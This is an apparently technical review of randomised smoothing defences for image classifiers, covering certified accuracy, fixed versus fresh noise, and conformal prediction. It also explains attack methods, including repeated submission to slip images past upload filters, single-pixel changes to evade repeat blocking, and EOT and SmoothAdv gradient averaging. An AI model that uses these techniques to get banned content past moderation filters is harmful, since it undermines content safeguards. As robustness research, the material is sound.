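A low error rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who needs only one misclassification and submits the same image until it happens. This attacker sees only the labels and doesn't need to optimise anything. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter is in roughly this position. Lucas and colleagues call the weakness the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

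If each answer uses fresh noise and is right with probability p, the chance that all N answers are right is p^N. At the 63% in the table, the chance of five correct answers in a row is about 10%. The attacker may not need to alter the image at all. If an unaltered image has p_A = 0.99, the chance of at least one wrong answer reaches one half after 69 submissions. Using more votes per answer slows this attacker down as long as the true class leads. With a hundred votes per answer and a 63% share for the true class, the attacker needs more than a hundred submissions to have an even chance of getting a wrong answer.

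How much this matters depends on what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) scores an attacker by success rate over N submitted samples. That measure suits cases where every failure has consequences, such as a blocked account. If failures have no consequences and one success is enough, p^N is the better measure.

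Lucas and colleagues propose fixing the random seed, so that the defender adds the same noise patterns to every image and a repeated image always gets the same answer. They argue that this is always at least as safe against repetition as fresh noise. That is true on average over the choice of seed, but not for every image. If an image is classified correctly 90% of the time with fresh noise, the fixed patterns may still cause an error on it, and then the answer is wrong every time.

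One experiment measured the effect of repeated attempts by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image with a network trained on noise. The labels for each image were shuffled into groups of n, and the majority label in each group counted as one simulated answer, giving 100,000/n answers per image. The fixed-seed version needed only one answer per image. Its accuracy stayed level however often the attacker tried, while accuracy with fresh noise kept falling, even when each answer was the majority of 100 labels. Repetition alone caused the decline, since these were ordinary test images.

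If a service draws fresh noise for each query but blocks exact repeats, for instance by storing its earlier answers, an attacker can still get another draw by changing one pixel by one level. A fixed noise pattern is harder to get around this way, because two nearly identical images with the same noise added will usually get the same label.

### Fixed noise against fresh noise

If the noise is fixed, an attacker who has the weights and knows the seed can optimise δ against the exact patterns the defender will use. Lucas and colleagues point out that fixing the noise also invalidates the certificate. CERTIFY treats its votes as a random sample, but an attacker who knows the patterns can search for an image on which those votes are misleading.

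Lucas and colleagues found that fixing the noise reduced the robustness of smoothing only slightly. They ran PGD on CIFAR-10 against fresh-noise and fixed-noise versions with increasing numbers of votes. From about five votes on, both had the same accuracy under attack. They conclude that the robustness comes from combining several predictions made near the original image, not from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise.

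This comparison doesn't answer the question for a one-vote defence, because the two versions matched only with about five or more votes. With a single fixed pattern η₀, the defence is an ordinary network, f(x + η₀), which combines no predictions, and PGD can attack it directly. The comparison also used only one attack, and two defences that perform equally under it could still differ under a better one.

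Five fixed patterns may be enough in practice, but existing theory doesn't explain why they should be. A theorem in *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) covers the same construction, a majority vote over noise drawn in advance and then kept. The vote performs nearly as well under attack as the random classifier if the number of patterns is at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. That number is enormous for images, since an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change to any of 17 levels. Suppose f is right on at least 75% of noisy copies after every one of these attacks. A standard calculation, which bounds the failure probability for each attack and adds up the bounds, then requires about 70,000 fixed patterns to protect one image with 99.9% confidence.

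Lucas and colleagues repeated the comparison on two defences that add noise to an image and then clean it up before classifying it. For the one that cleans the image with an energy-based model (a network that scores how natural an image looks), fixed and fresh noise gave nearly identical results, even when the defence made only one noisy copy. The other, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Its results on CIFAR-10 were less clear-cut:

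| Noise used by DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The same pattern every time | 67% |
| Two patterns in alternation | 83% |
| Three patterns in rotation | 88% |
| Fresh noise | 88% |

Because the fixed version kept about three quarters of the original's accuracy, Lucas and colleagues attribute most of the robustness to the denoising. But removing the randomness lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, and adding a second pattern recovered 16 of them. If the patterns alternate, the attacker may compute a gradient with one pattern and face another at the next step or in the final test. So even a little variation may be enough to disrupt an attack that doesn't average over the noise.

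Other tests of the same purifier support this reading. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured 89% accuracy without an attack. Twenty steps of PGD reduced it to 69% with one noise sample per gradient and to 56% with ten. An attack that leaves accuracy at 88% is therefore probably weak. They also gave the attacker every random number the defence would use, and the two purifiers they tested this way lost most of their robustness.

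Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, divide the measured robustness of such a defence into two parts. The first is the robustness that remains when the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it. The second comes from the attacker's difficulty in finding the best direction when the noise varies. The published CIFAR-10 robustness estimates they cite include 46.84% with gradients averaged over the noise and 16.8% with known noise. If these two estimates are comparable, the second part accounts for about 30 percentage points.

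Those 30 points may be real, since an attacker facing fresh noise has to choose δ before the draw. But they don't show that the model itself has become less sensitive to perturbations. The claim that randomness contributes nothing is well supported for smoothing with five or more votes, but much less so for a defence that makes a single noisy pass.

### What theory promises over many images

In principle, randomness can help a defender. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, model attack and defence as a zero-sum game and show that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one can outperform it. For example, suppose two networks both classify an image correctly, and each has a perturbation that fools it but not the other. If the defender always uses the same network, the attacker can fool it every time.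 If the defender instead picks a network by coin toss after the attacker has chosen a perturbation, either perturbation works only half the time.

The paper's random classifier kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. This result doesn't imply that adding Gaussian noise to an existing network improves it. The advantage also assumes that the attacker gets only one try per image. In the coin-toss example, an attacker who can submit the same image five times succeeds at least once 97% of the time.

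Pinot, Meunier and colleagues began a separate theory for Gaussian noise in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) and extended it in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021). The later paper treats the classifier's output as a probability distribution over labels and defines its loss on an image as the probability of a wrong label. It calls a classifier robust if no attack up to length r can change this distribution much. One of its measures of change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

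The argument has three steps:

1. The noise clouds around x and x + δ differ in total variation by exactly 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1.
2. Applying f to both clouds can't increase the difference, because processing data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart.
3. The probability of the correct label therefore falls by at most that amount on every image, and so does the average accuracy.

For attacks up to length r, this gives

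accuracy under attack ≥ accuracy without attack − ( 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1 )

The subtracted term is the largest drop that the earlier one-vote bound allows for any value of p_A. For an attack of length 2σ, this is 68 percentage points. If p_A is known to be 0.99, the one-vote bound allows a drop of only 36 points, from 99% to 63%. The new bound is looser because it holds for every image, whatever its p_A.

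For a low-compute defence, the defender needs only the average accuracy without an attack. One noise draw per image is enough to estimate this, even though it gives almost no information about the individual image. Over 10,000 independent test images, an accuracy near 82% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

Pinot and colleagues tested this with a 28-layer network that they trained and ran with noise, classifying each image once. They report over 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5. The drop is about what the formula gives for σ = 0.5. Their theory takes pixel values from −1 to 1, so if the experiments do too, an attack of length 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. Pinot and colleagues consider the guarantees insufficient for attacks longer than 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and longer than 0.3 on CIFAR-100,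 a similar dataset with 100 classes.

The same distance gives a guarantee for g. The leading label stays in the lead after the attack if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least twice the largest change the attack can make to either probability. For two classes with p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, this gives a radius of 0.33, compared with 0.58 from the theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

Pinot and colleagues conclude from this result that an attacker can cause errors only on images where the classifier was already unsure. This conclusion holds for g but not for the one-vote classifier. In the earlier table, an attack of length 0.25 can't change g's label, but it may reduce the chance that one vote is correct from 99% to 91%.

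### One noisy pass for a set of labels

A single noise draw can also support a formal guarantee if the classifier may return several labels. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This probability is called the coverage. Earlier methods that used smoothing to protect the coverage against attack needed many noisy copies of each image. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one. Their method, RCP1, works as follows:

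1. Collect calibration images with known labels, from the same source as the images to come.
2. Add one noise draw to each and record the score that the network gives the true label, for instance its predicted probability.
3. Find a threshold that the required share of these scores reaches, with a small correction for the number of images.
4. For a new image, add one noise draw and return every label whose score reaches the threshold.

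Without an attack, the true label's score on the new image is as likely as any calibration score to fall below the threshold, so coverage is as intended. To allow for an attack, Zargarbashi and colleagues hold the threshold fixed and consider one image. The true label's score on a noisy copy either reaches the threshold or doesn't, so this is a two-class problem and the one-vote bound applies. If the score reaches the threshold with probability β before an attack of length r, it does so with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ) afterwards.

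The value of β differs from image to image and nobody knows it. The method avoids having to estimate it because the bound is a convex function of β, one whose graph curves upward. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. If the average coverage without an attack is at least C, the average coverage under attack is therefore at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(C) − r/σ )

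The defender compensates by calibrating the threshold for higher coverage. With σ = 0.5, keeping 90% coverage against attacks of length 0.25 requires about 96% coverage on unattacked images. For attacks of length 0.5, it requires about 99%.

The same step works for accuracy. If one vote is right on 82% of unattacked images, it is right on at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.82) − r/σ) of attacked ones. With r = σ this is 47%, slightly better than the 44% given by the total variation bound.

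Aiming higher makes the sets larger. On CIFAR-10, with a 90% target, the sets contained an average of 2.7 labels for attacks up to 0.06, 3.7 for 0.25 and 5.3 for 0.5. For 0.75 they contained all ten labels, so they were always correct but uninformative. The best earlier method, BinCP, needed roughly 64 to 128 noisy copies per image to produce sets of similar size. With a large diffusion model and classifier, RCP1 processed 5,000 ImageNet pictures in under three minutes, while BinCP with 128 copies took almost six hours.

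One draw is enough because the guarantee doesn't require knowing how f behaves around the new image. The guarantee is an average over images, calibration sets and noise draws, so some images may have far less than 90% coverage, and a user can't tell whether a particular set misses the true label. Earlier robust methods guarantee that if the set for a clean image contains the true label, the set for the attacked image does too. Zargarbashi and colleagues guarantee only that the sets for attacked images contain the true label often enough on average.

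A certificate for g, by contrast, guarantees that the label of one particular image does not change within the radius. RCP1 does not guarantee that an image's prediction set stays the same. Its sets vary more from run to run than those of BinCP, and the same image can get two labels on one run and five on the next. The coverage guarantee also requires fresh noise, because, as Zargarbashi and colleagues note, an attacker can push coverage below its target if the noise is fixed. Fixing the seed to stop an attacker who repeats the same image therefore invalidates the guarantee.

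## Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Researchers usually summarise a defence as a percentage of a test set, either certified accuracy or accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy comes from a proof and tends to understate how robust a classifier is, while accuracy under attack comes from an experiment and tends to overstate it. Published work on smoothing often reports the two for different classifiers or different sets of perturbations, in which case they can't be compared.

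### A lower and an upper limit

For a given classifier, norm and distance r, the true robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly at every point within distance r. Nobody can check every such point for a large network, so this number is unknown, but it can be bounded above and below.

The certified accuracy of g at r is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues cannot know p_A exactly, so they report an approximation, the share of images for which CERTIFY returns the correct label and a radius of at least r. With α = 0.001, false certificates raise this share by at most 0.1 percentage points on average.

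The empirical robust accuracy at r is the share of test images still labelled correctly after a particular attack limited to distance r. Apart from the small allowance for false certificates,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

The first inequality holds because a valid certificate rules out every successful attack within r. The second holds because an image that is safe from every attack is also safe from the one the researchers tried. If a classifier has a certified accuracy of 49% and an attack leaves 60% of the labels correct, its true robust accuracy lies between 49% and 60%. More votes or a better proof can raise the lower limit, and a better attack can reduce the upper one.

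All three quantities must refer to the same classifier, noise level, norm, radius and test images. Even then, a wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack may mean that the certificate is too cautious, the attack is too weak, or both. Delattre and colleagues, who set out to explain this gap, acknowledge that their accuracy under attack is probably slightly too high because they did not attack the smoothed classifier directly. Salman and colleagues used gradients averaged over the noise to attack smoothed classifiers directly.

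*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that robustness under attack exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and attributes the gap to a conservative Clopper–Pearson bound with 200 votes. The bound is conservative, since at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, 200 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.46. But the attack was designed against a different model and then tried on the smoothed one, so it may simply have been weak. The gap is also hard to interpret because the attack used an ℓ∞ budget, while the certificates were in ℓ2.

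The two percentages also had different denominators, as the paper points out. Certified accuracy was measured over all the test samples, while robustness under attack was measured only over those classified correctly beforehand. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of samples and is still right on 90% of those under attack. Its accuracy under attack is then 72% of the whole test set. A certified accuracy of 70% would be 2 points lower than that, although comparing it directly with the 90% would suggest a gap of 20 points.

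### A certificate from 100,000 votes and a system that runs one

A certified accuracy of 50% for g guarantees only that one vote is right on some smaller percentage of attacked images. If g has certified radius R on an image, the earlier lower bound on the chance that one vote is right under an attack of length r is Φ((R − r)/σ). Averaging this bound over the test set turns a table of certified accuracies into a guarantee for the one-vote classifier.

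Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, give such a table for a CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.25. For an attack of length 0.5, it implies the following:

| Certified radius of g | Share of test images | Minimum chance that one vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 32.4% | 84% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 17.6% | 50% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 16.7% | 16% |
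| 0 to 0.25 | 14.6% | 2% |

The first two rows add up to 50%, the certified accuracy of g at radius 0.5. Multiplying the last two columns in each row and adding the products gives 39% for the one-vote classifier. The real figure may be higher, but someone running a single vote could claim only 39% from these certificates, provided the attacker can't predict the noise.

### A certificate for g and a system that runs n votes

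With more votes, the system behaves more like g, but it can still fail inside the certified radius. For example, if an image has a certified radius of 0.52 at σ = 0.25, an attack of length 0.5 may leave only 53% of its noisy copies correctly classified. That is enough for g to return the correct label, but a plain majority of 100 votes does so only about 70% of the time. PREDICT would abstain more than 99% of the time with 100 votes, but would almost always return the correct label with 10,000.

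PREDICT keeps part of the guarantee however few votes it uses, because it rarely returns a label different from g's. If g is correct on an image and has a valid certificate there, an attack within the radius can make PREDICT abstain, but at α = 0.001 PREDICT returns a wrong label at most 0.1% of the time. A bare majority vote does not have this bound on its errors.

A subtler version of this error involves two classifiers with the same weights. Networks trained on attacked images resist attacks well but perform poorly under Gaussian noise. To certify such networks, Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, use noisy images to recalibrate the layers that normalise the network's internal signals, and choose a noise level for each test image. For one CIFAR-10 network, this raised certified accuracy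 at radius 0.5 from 24% to 54%.

Nandy and colleagues describe the result as empirical and certified robustness in the same classifier. But the certificate applies to the recalibrated network voting over noisy copies, while the empirical robustness they preserve is that of the original network without noise, so neither figure bounds the other. Choosing σ separately for each image is also a problem, because the theorem assumes the same σ before and after the attack, and an altered image could lead the system to choose a different one. Sun and colleagues note that early methods with a variable σ usually broke the guarantee for similar reasons, although later ones have repaired it.

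### An ℓ2 certificate and an ℓ∞ attack

An ℓ2 certificate covers an ℓ∞ attack only if the longest perturbation the attacker can make fits inside the certified radius. Changing each of d values by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d. A 224 × 224 colour picture has d = 150,528 values, and √d ≈ 388. A certified radius of 0.5 therefore covers an ℓ∞ change of

0.5 / 388 ≈ 0.0013 ≈ 0.33/255

That is a third of the smallest brightness change an 8-bit image can store. The table shows the ℓ2 radius needed to cover larger ℓ∞ changes.

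| Change allowed to every value | Radius needed, CIFAR-10 | Radius needed, 224 × 224 picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.09 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |

With 100,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.001, the largest certifiable radius is 3.81σ. To cover an 8/255 attack on the larger picture, σ would therefore have to be at least 3.2. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on unattacked ImageNet pictures had already fallen to 44% at σ = 1.0.

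An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change 254 of the 150,528 values by 8 levels each, or a single value by 127 levels. An ℓ∞ attack limited to 8/255 can't change any value by more than 8 levels, so a classifier that survives it may still fail against an ℓ2 attack of length 0.5. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so accuracy under one attack doesn't bound robustness to the other.

An ℓ1 radius limits the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 84% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. This claim is easier to meet than an ℓ2 claim at the same radius, where published results are around 63%. Every change with an ℓ1 length of at most 0.5 also has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, but the reverse is false. The method also computes its radii from a linear approximation of the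 network, so they depend on how accurate that approximation is.

### How abstentions are counted

Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, like a wrong label. This keeps it a lower limit but makes certified accuracy at radius 0 stricter than ordinary accuracy. If the correct label gets 45% of the noisy copies and no other label gets more than 20%, g is correct, but CERTIFY will almost always abstain because it can't show that the correct label's share exceeds one half.

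Accuracy without a certificate can change considerably depending on how abstentions are counted. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, PREDICT with 100 votes was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. Leaving the abstentions out of the denominator would raise its accuracy to 74%. The effect could be larger under attack, since an attacker can cause abstentions on purpose.

Whether an abstention counts as a failure depends on what happens next. An upload filter can send uncertain pictures to a human reviewer, in which case an abstention causes a delay but lets nothing through. For a vehicle that has to act immediately, an abstention may be as bad as an error. Reporting the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately lets readers decide how much each matters for their application.

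Certified accuracy can also rise while accuracy on clean images falls. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested classifiers that use an image generator to remove the noise before labelling the picture, and that can repeat this process and take a vote. On 250 ImageNet pictures, going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy at radius 0 but lowered accuracy on clean images. The paper's explanation is that voting increases the share of the correct label on easy images, which makes them easier to certify. On harder images, where a wrong label is the most frequent prediction, voting can remove the occasional correct answer.

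### Certified accuracy on ImageNet since 2019

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with a classifier that was 67% accurate without an attack. They tested 500 images, with 100,000 votes for each. Later in 2019, Salman and colleagues reached 56% by training the base classifier on adversarial images made against the smoothed classifier. The largest gains since then have come from a method that Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

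Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report 74% accuracy at radius 0.5 and 79% on unattacked images. They trained the classifier on the denoised images on which it performed worst.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Training on attacks against g (2019) | 56% | 45% | 28% |
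| Diffusion denoising, classifier adapted to it (2022) | 68% | 59% | 39% |
| Diffusion denoising, training on the hardest cases (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% |

The last two rows come from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who used 100 votes to choose each picture's label and another 10,000 to certify it, with α = 0.001. They tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so the 95% confidence interval for the 74% runs from about 64% to 82%. Their lead over the 2022 method at radius 0.5 is six pictures. The improvement since 2019 is too large to be chance, but some of it comes from bigger networks, including a denoiser with 552 million parameters.

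Diffusion methods still led in May 2026, according to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), which claims to beat every other kind of certified defence on ImageNet. The 45% in the table is the figure that paper lists for training on attacks. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, claim an average gain of 5.3 percentage points over the 2022 method with about one eighty-fifth of the computation. They merge the denoiser and the classifier into one network, which reduces the computation per vote, and describe 10,000 or 100,000 votes as typical. One earlier diffusion method took up to 52 minutes to certify a single picture with 10,000 votes.

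None of these percentages would hold with only a few votes. At σ = 0.5, the lower of the two noise levels that Hedayatnia and colleagues used on ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 equals 1σ, and certifying it requires at least 40 votes.

Some defences avoid voting by limiting how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. *LipNeXt* (2026), one such defence, argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high when a guarantee must be absolute. For a few-vote system, a more practical advantage of these deterministic certificates is that they apply to the network that actually answers the user.

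### Why average certified radius can mislead

Many papers summarise certified accuracy across radii with one number, the average certified radius, in which wrong labels and abstentions count as zero. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it.

Their simplest objection involves a classifier that ignores the image and always returns the same class. All its votes agree, so whenever that class happens to be correct, it gets the largest radius the number of votes allows. Sun and colleagues compare it with a useful classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly, on a test set with two equally common classes. At σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the average radii are:

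| Votes | Always the same class | Right on 90% of noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of votes grows, and the useless classifier stays ahead above 200 votes. With enough votes, its average certified radius can exceed any limit, even though it is wrong on half the images.

This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. Increasing p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as increasing p_A from 0 to 0.76. An image with p_A below one half adds nothing to the average radius, so a training method can raise the average by improving easy images and neglecting hard ones. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that scores well but never learns certain faces.

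Sun and colleagues tested this by discarding hard images during training, showing the network easy ones more often, and searching for noise that still made it misclassify the easy ones. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average certified radius rose from 0.562 with ordinary noise training to 0.760, slightly above the best earlier method. Certified accuracy rose from 24% to 39% at radius 1.0 but fell from 69% to 59% at radius 0. They acknowledge that the gain at large radii is real, but the average does not show the loss at small radii.

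Average radius can also exaggerate how much a defender who needs only a small radius loses by using fewer votes. In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison of 100,000 votes with 100, the average radius fell by more than half, but certified accuracy at radius 0.25 fell by only a fifth. Much of the drop in the average came from easy images whose radii were limited by the lower maximum that 100 votes can certify.

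Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius if the number of votes and α are fixed. If those settings vary, they recommend reporting the distribution of p_A across the test set, estimated with many votes, such as 100,000. A defender can use this distribution to calculate how a network would perform with any number of votes. For a one-vote system, the distribution should include the correct label's probability on every image, even where it is below one half.

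## How an attacker averages gradients over the noise

A defender learns little from measuring accuracy under a weak attack, and noise at inference makes a strong attack harder to run. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, but the loss on a noisy copy of the input depends on the noise. If an attacker computes the gradient for only one noise sample, the resulting direction works against that sample but may hardly work against the one the defender draws later. Averaging the gradient over many samples gives a direction that works against most of them.

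### Expectation over transformation

The technique comes from attacks on physical objects. A printed adversarial image often stops fooling a classifier when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building such changes into the optimisation, and called the method expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a distribution of transformations t, such as rotations and changes of brightness, and looks for one image x′ that does well on average over all of them:

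maximise E[ log P(target label | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ distance between t(x′) and t(x) ]

The first term rewards the attacker's target label, the second penalises visible change, and λ sets the balance between them. At each gradient step, the attacker samples new transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the gradients.

Athalye and colleagues tried this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a randomly chosen target label for each. The transformations combined rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and Gaussian noise. Over 1,000 new transformations per picture, the classifier returned the target label 96.4% of the time on average and the correct label 0.9% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

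Randomised smoothing uses only one of these transformations, t(x) = x + η, and it is an easy one to attack. The attacker knows the distribution of the noise and can sample it at almost no cost, and adding noise doesn't interfere with back-propagation. The distance term simplifies too, because the noise cancels in t(x′) − t(x), so the ordinary budget ε can replace it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applied EOT to classifiers that randomise their input, using the identity

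∇ E[ F(x + η) ] = E[ ∇F(x + η) ]

where F is again the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The attacker can't compute the left side, but can estimate the right side by sampling.

### The attack loop for Gaussian noise

Combining EOT with PGD gives the following procedure:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Draw m noise samples η₁, …, ηₘ from N(0, σ²I), the distribution the defender uses.
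3. For each sample, run the network on x + δ + ηᵢ and back-propagate to get the gradient gᵢ of the loss.
4. Average the gradients: ḡ = (g₁ + … + gₘ)/m.
5. Under an ℓ2 budget, add α · ḡ/‖ḡ‖₂ to δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, add α · sign(ḡ), as the attack library *Torchattacks* (2020) does.
6. Project δ back into the budget.
7. Return to step 2 until T steps are complete, then submit x + δ.

The submitted image contains none of the attacker's noise. The number of attack samples m does not depend on the number of votes n, because even against a single vote the attacker has to prepare for the whole noise distribution.

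The loop computes T × m gradients, or 2,560 for 20 steps with 128 samples. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so the loop takes about as long as 7,700 forward passes. At the speed that Cohen and colleagues reported for voting on ImageNet, the attack would take about ten seconds per picture. That is thousands of times as long as one vote, but less than a tenth of the time needed for a certificate from 100,000 votes. The attacker runs the loop only once for an image they can submit many times.

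### How many samples give a useful direction

Each sampled gradient is the true average gradient G plus an error that depends on the noise draw. The errors are independent and average to zero. Averaging m of them therefore divides their variance by m and their typical length by √m. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the error is almost perpendicular to G. If a single error is typically r times as long as G, Pythagoras' theorem gives the cosine of the angle between the averaged gradient and G:

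cosine = 1 / √(1 + r²/m)

The table shows the case r = 3, where the noise in one gradient is three times the signal. The last column matters for ℓ∞ attacks, which use only the signs of the gradient. Its values hold if the errors are Gaussian and both signal and error are spread evenly over the pixel values.

| Attack samples (m) | Length of error relative to G | Cosine with G | Pixel values with the right sign |
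|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.32 | 63% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.71 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.96 | over 99.9% |

For a small ℓ2 step, the cosine is also the fraction of the largest possible increase in average loss that the attacker achieves. With one sample, a step raises the average loss by about a third as much as a step of the same length along G. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 only improves the cosine from 0.96 to just under 1. The number of samples needed to reach a given cosine grows with r², so if the noise were 30 times the signal, the attacker would need 900 samples to reach 0.71.

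The attacker doesn't know the true direction G, but can still estimate how closely an average matches it by comparing two averages, each from its own m samples. The cosine between the two averages equals the square of the cosine each has with G. If two averages of nine gradients have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.71 with G.

The ratio r depends on the network, the image and σ. When r is small, averaging adds little: at r = 0.3, a single sample reaches 0.96. This may be why *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found EOT no stronger than ordinary PGD against a defence that randomises a network's internal features. The paper concludes that single gradients were reliable there, but the result could be the same if something else were limiting both attacks.

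### The average loss and the loss of the average

The obvious quantity for the attacker to maximise is the average log-loss over the noise,

E[ −log F(x + δ + η) ]

Salman and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target. Their attack, SmoothAdv, averages the probabilities first and takes the logarithm afterwards:

−log E[ F(x + δ + η) ]

By Jensen's inequality, which also appeared in the argument for training on noise, the average log-loss is never smaller than the log-loss of the average probability. This helps in training but not in an attack, because an attacker can raise the average log-loss while barely changing the log-loss of the average probability.

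Suppose there are two classes and ten equally likely noise draws, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations:

| Perturbation | Probability of the correct label on each copy | Average log-loss | SmoothAdv loss | One vote is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on nine copies, 10⁻¹⁰ on one | 2.40 | 0.21 | 90% |
| B | 0.4 on all ten | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |

Suppose perturbation A fools the network with extreme confidence on one noisy copy of the input, and perturbation B fools it narrowly on every copy. An attacker who maximises the average log-loss picks A, while SmoothAdv picks B. The defender returns only a label, so A's extreme confidence doesn't help the attacker.

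SmoothAdv and the average log-loss also differ in their gradients. Both combine the log-loss gradients of the individual copies, but SmoothAdv weights each one by the network's probability for the correct label. A copy on which that probability has fallen to 1% gets about a hundredth of the weight of one at 99%. SmoothAdv therefore focuses less on copies that the network already gets wrong, while the average log-loss gives them the same weight as the rest.

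This problem affects attacks that accept any wrong label. The original EOT objective instead averages log P(target), where the target is a label the attacker chooses. By Jensen's inequality, this average can't exceed the logarithm of the target's average probability, so raising it raises a lower bound on that probability.

An attacker facing a one-vote defence wants to lower P( f(x + δ + η) = y ), the chance that one noisy copy gets the correct label y. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses this expected accuracy over the noise to measure the performance of a model that draws one sample per input. SmoothAdv minimises a smooth substitute, which replaces the count of right and wrong labels with F, the probability the network gives to y. The substitute is imperfect because, with two classes, if F is 0.6 on every noisy copy, its average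 is 0.6 but a single vote is always right.

Salman and colleagues show that sharpening the softmax, the function that turns the network's scores into probabilities, brings the approximate objective closer to the exact one. In the limit, the softmax output F is 1 for the top label and 0 for the rest, which gives the exact objective. But a sharper softmax makes the objective harder to optimise, and they leave open whether an intermediate setting would improve the attack.

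The same objective works against g, where the attack succeeds once one wrong label overtakes the correct one and gains nothing from going further. When the prediction comes from one vote, the attacker benefits from continuing past that point, because every percentage point taken from the correct label adds a percentage point to the attacker's success rate.

### Two estimates of the SmoothAdv gradient

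The attacker can't compute the expectation inside the logarithm exactly. Salman and colleagues compare two ways of estimating the gradient from samples.

The plug-in estimator replaces the expectation by an average over m noise samples and differentiates the result:

−∇ log( (1/m) Σ F(x + δ + ηᵢ) ) = − Σ ∇F(x + δ + ηᵢ) / Σ F(x + δ + ηᵢ)

This estimator is biased, so its average over many repetitions differs from the true gradient, because it divides by a random quantity. The bias goes away as m grows, and Salman and colleagues got their strongest attacks with this estimator despite the bias. The right-hand side may explain why. The numerator, divided by m, is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average probability. The denominator is a single number, so it changes the estimate's length but not its direction, and PGD in the form above removes that effect by rescaling every step to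 a fixed length.

With m = 1, the plug-in estimator is the log-loss gradient of one noisy copy, so SmoothAdv and the average log-loss are the same attack. The choice between them matters only with two or more samples.

The second estimator uses Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian noise:

∇ E[ F(x + δ + η) ] = E[ (η/σ²) · F(x + δ + η) ]

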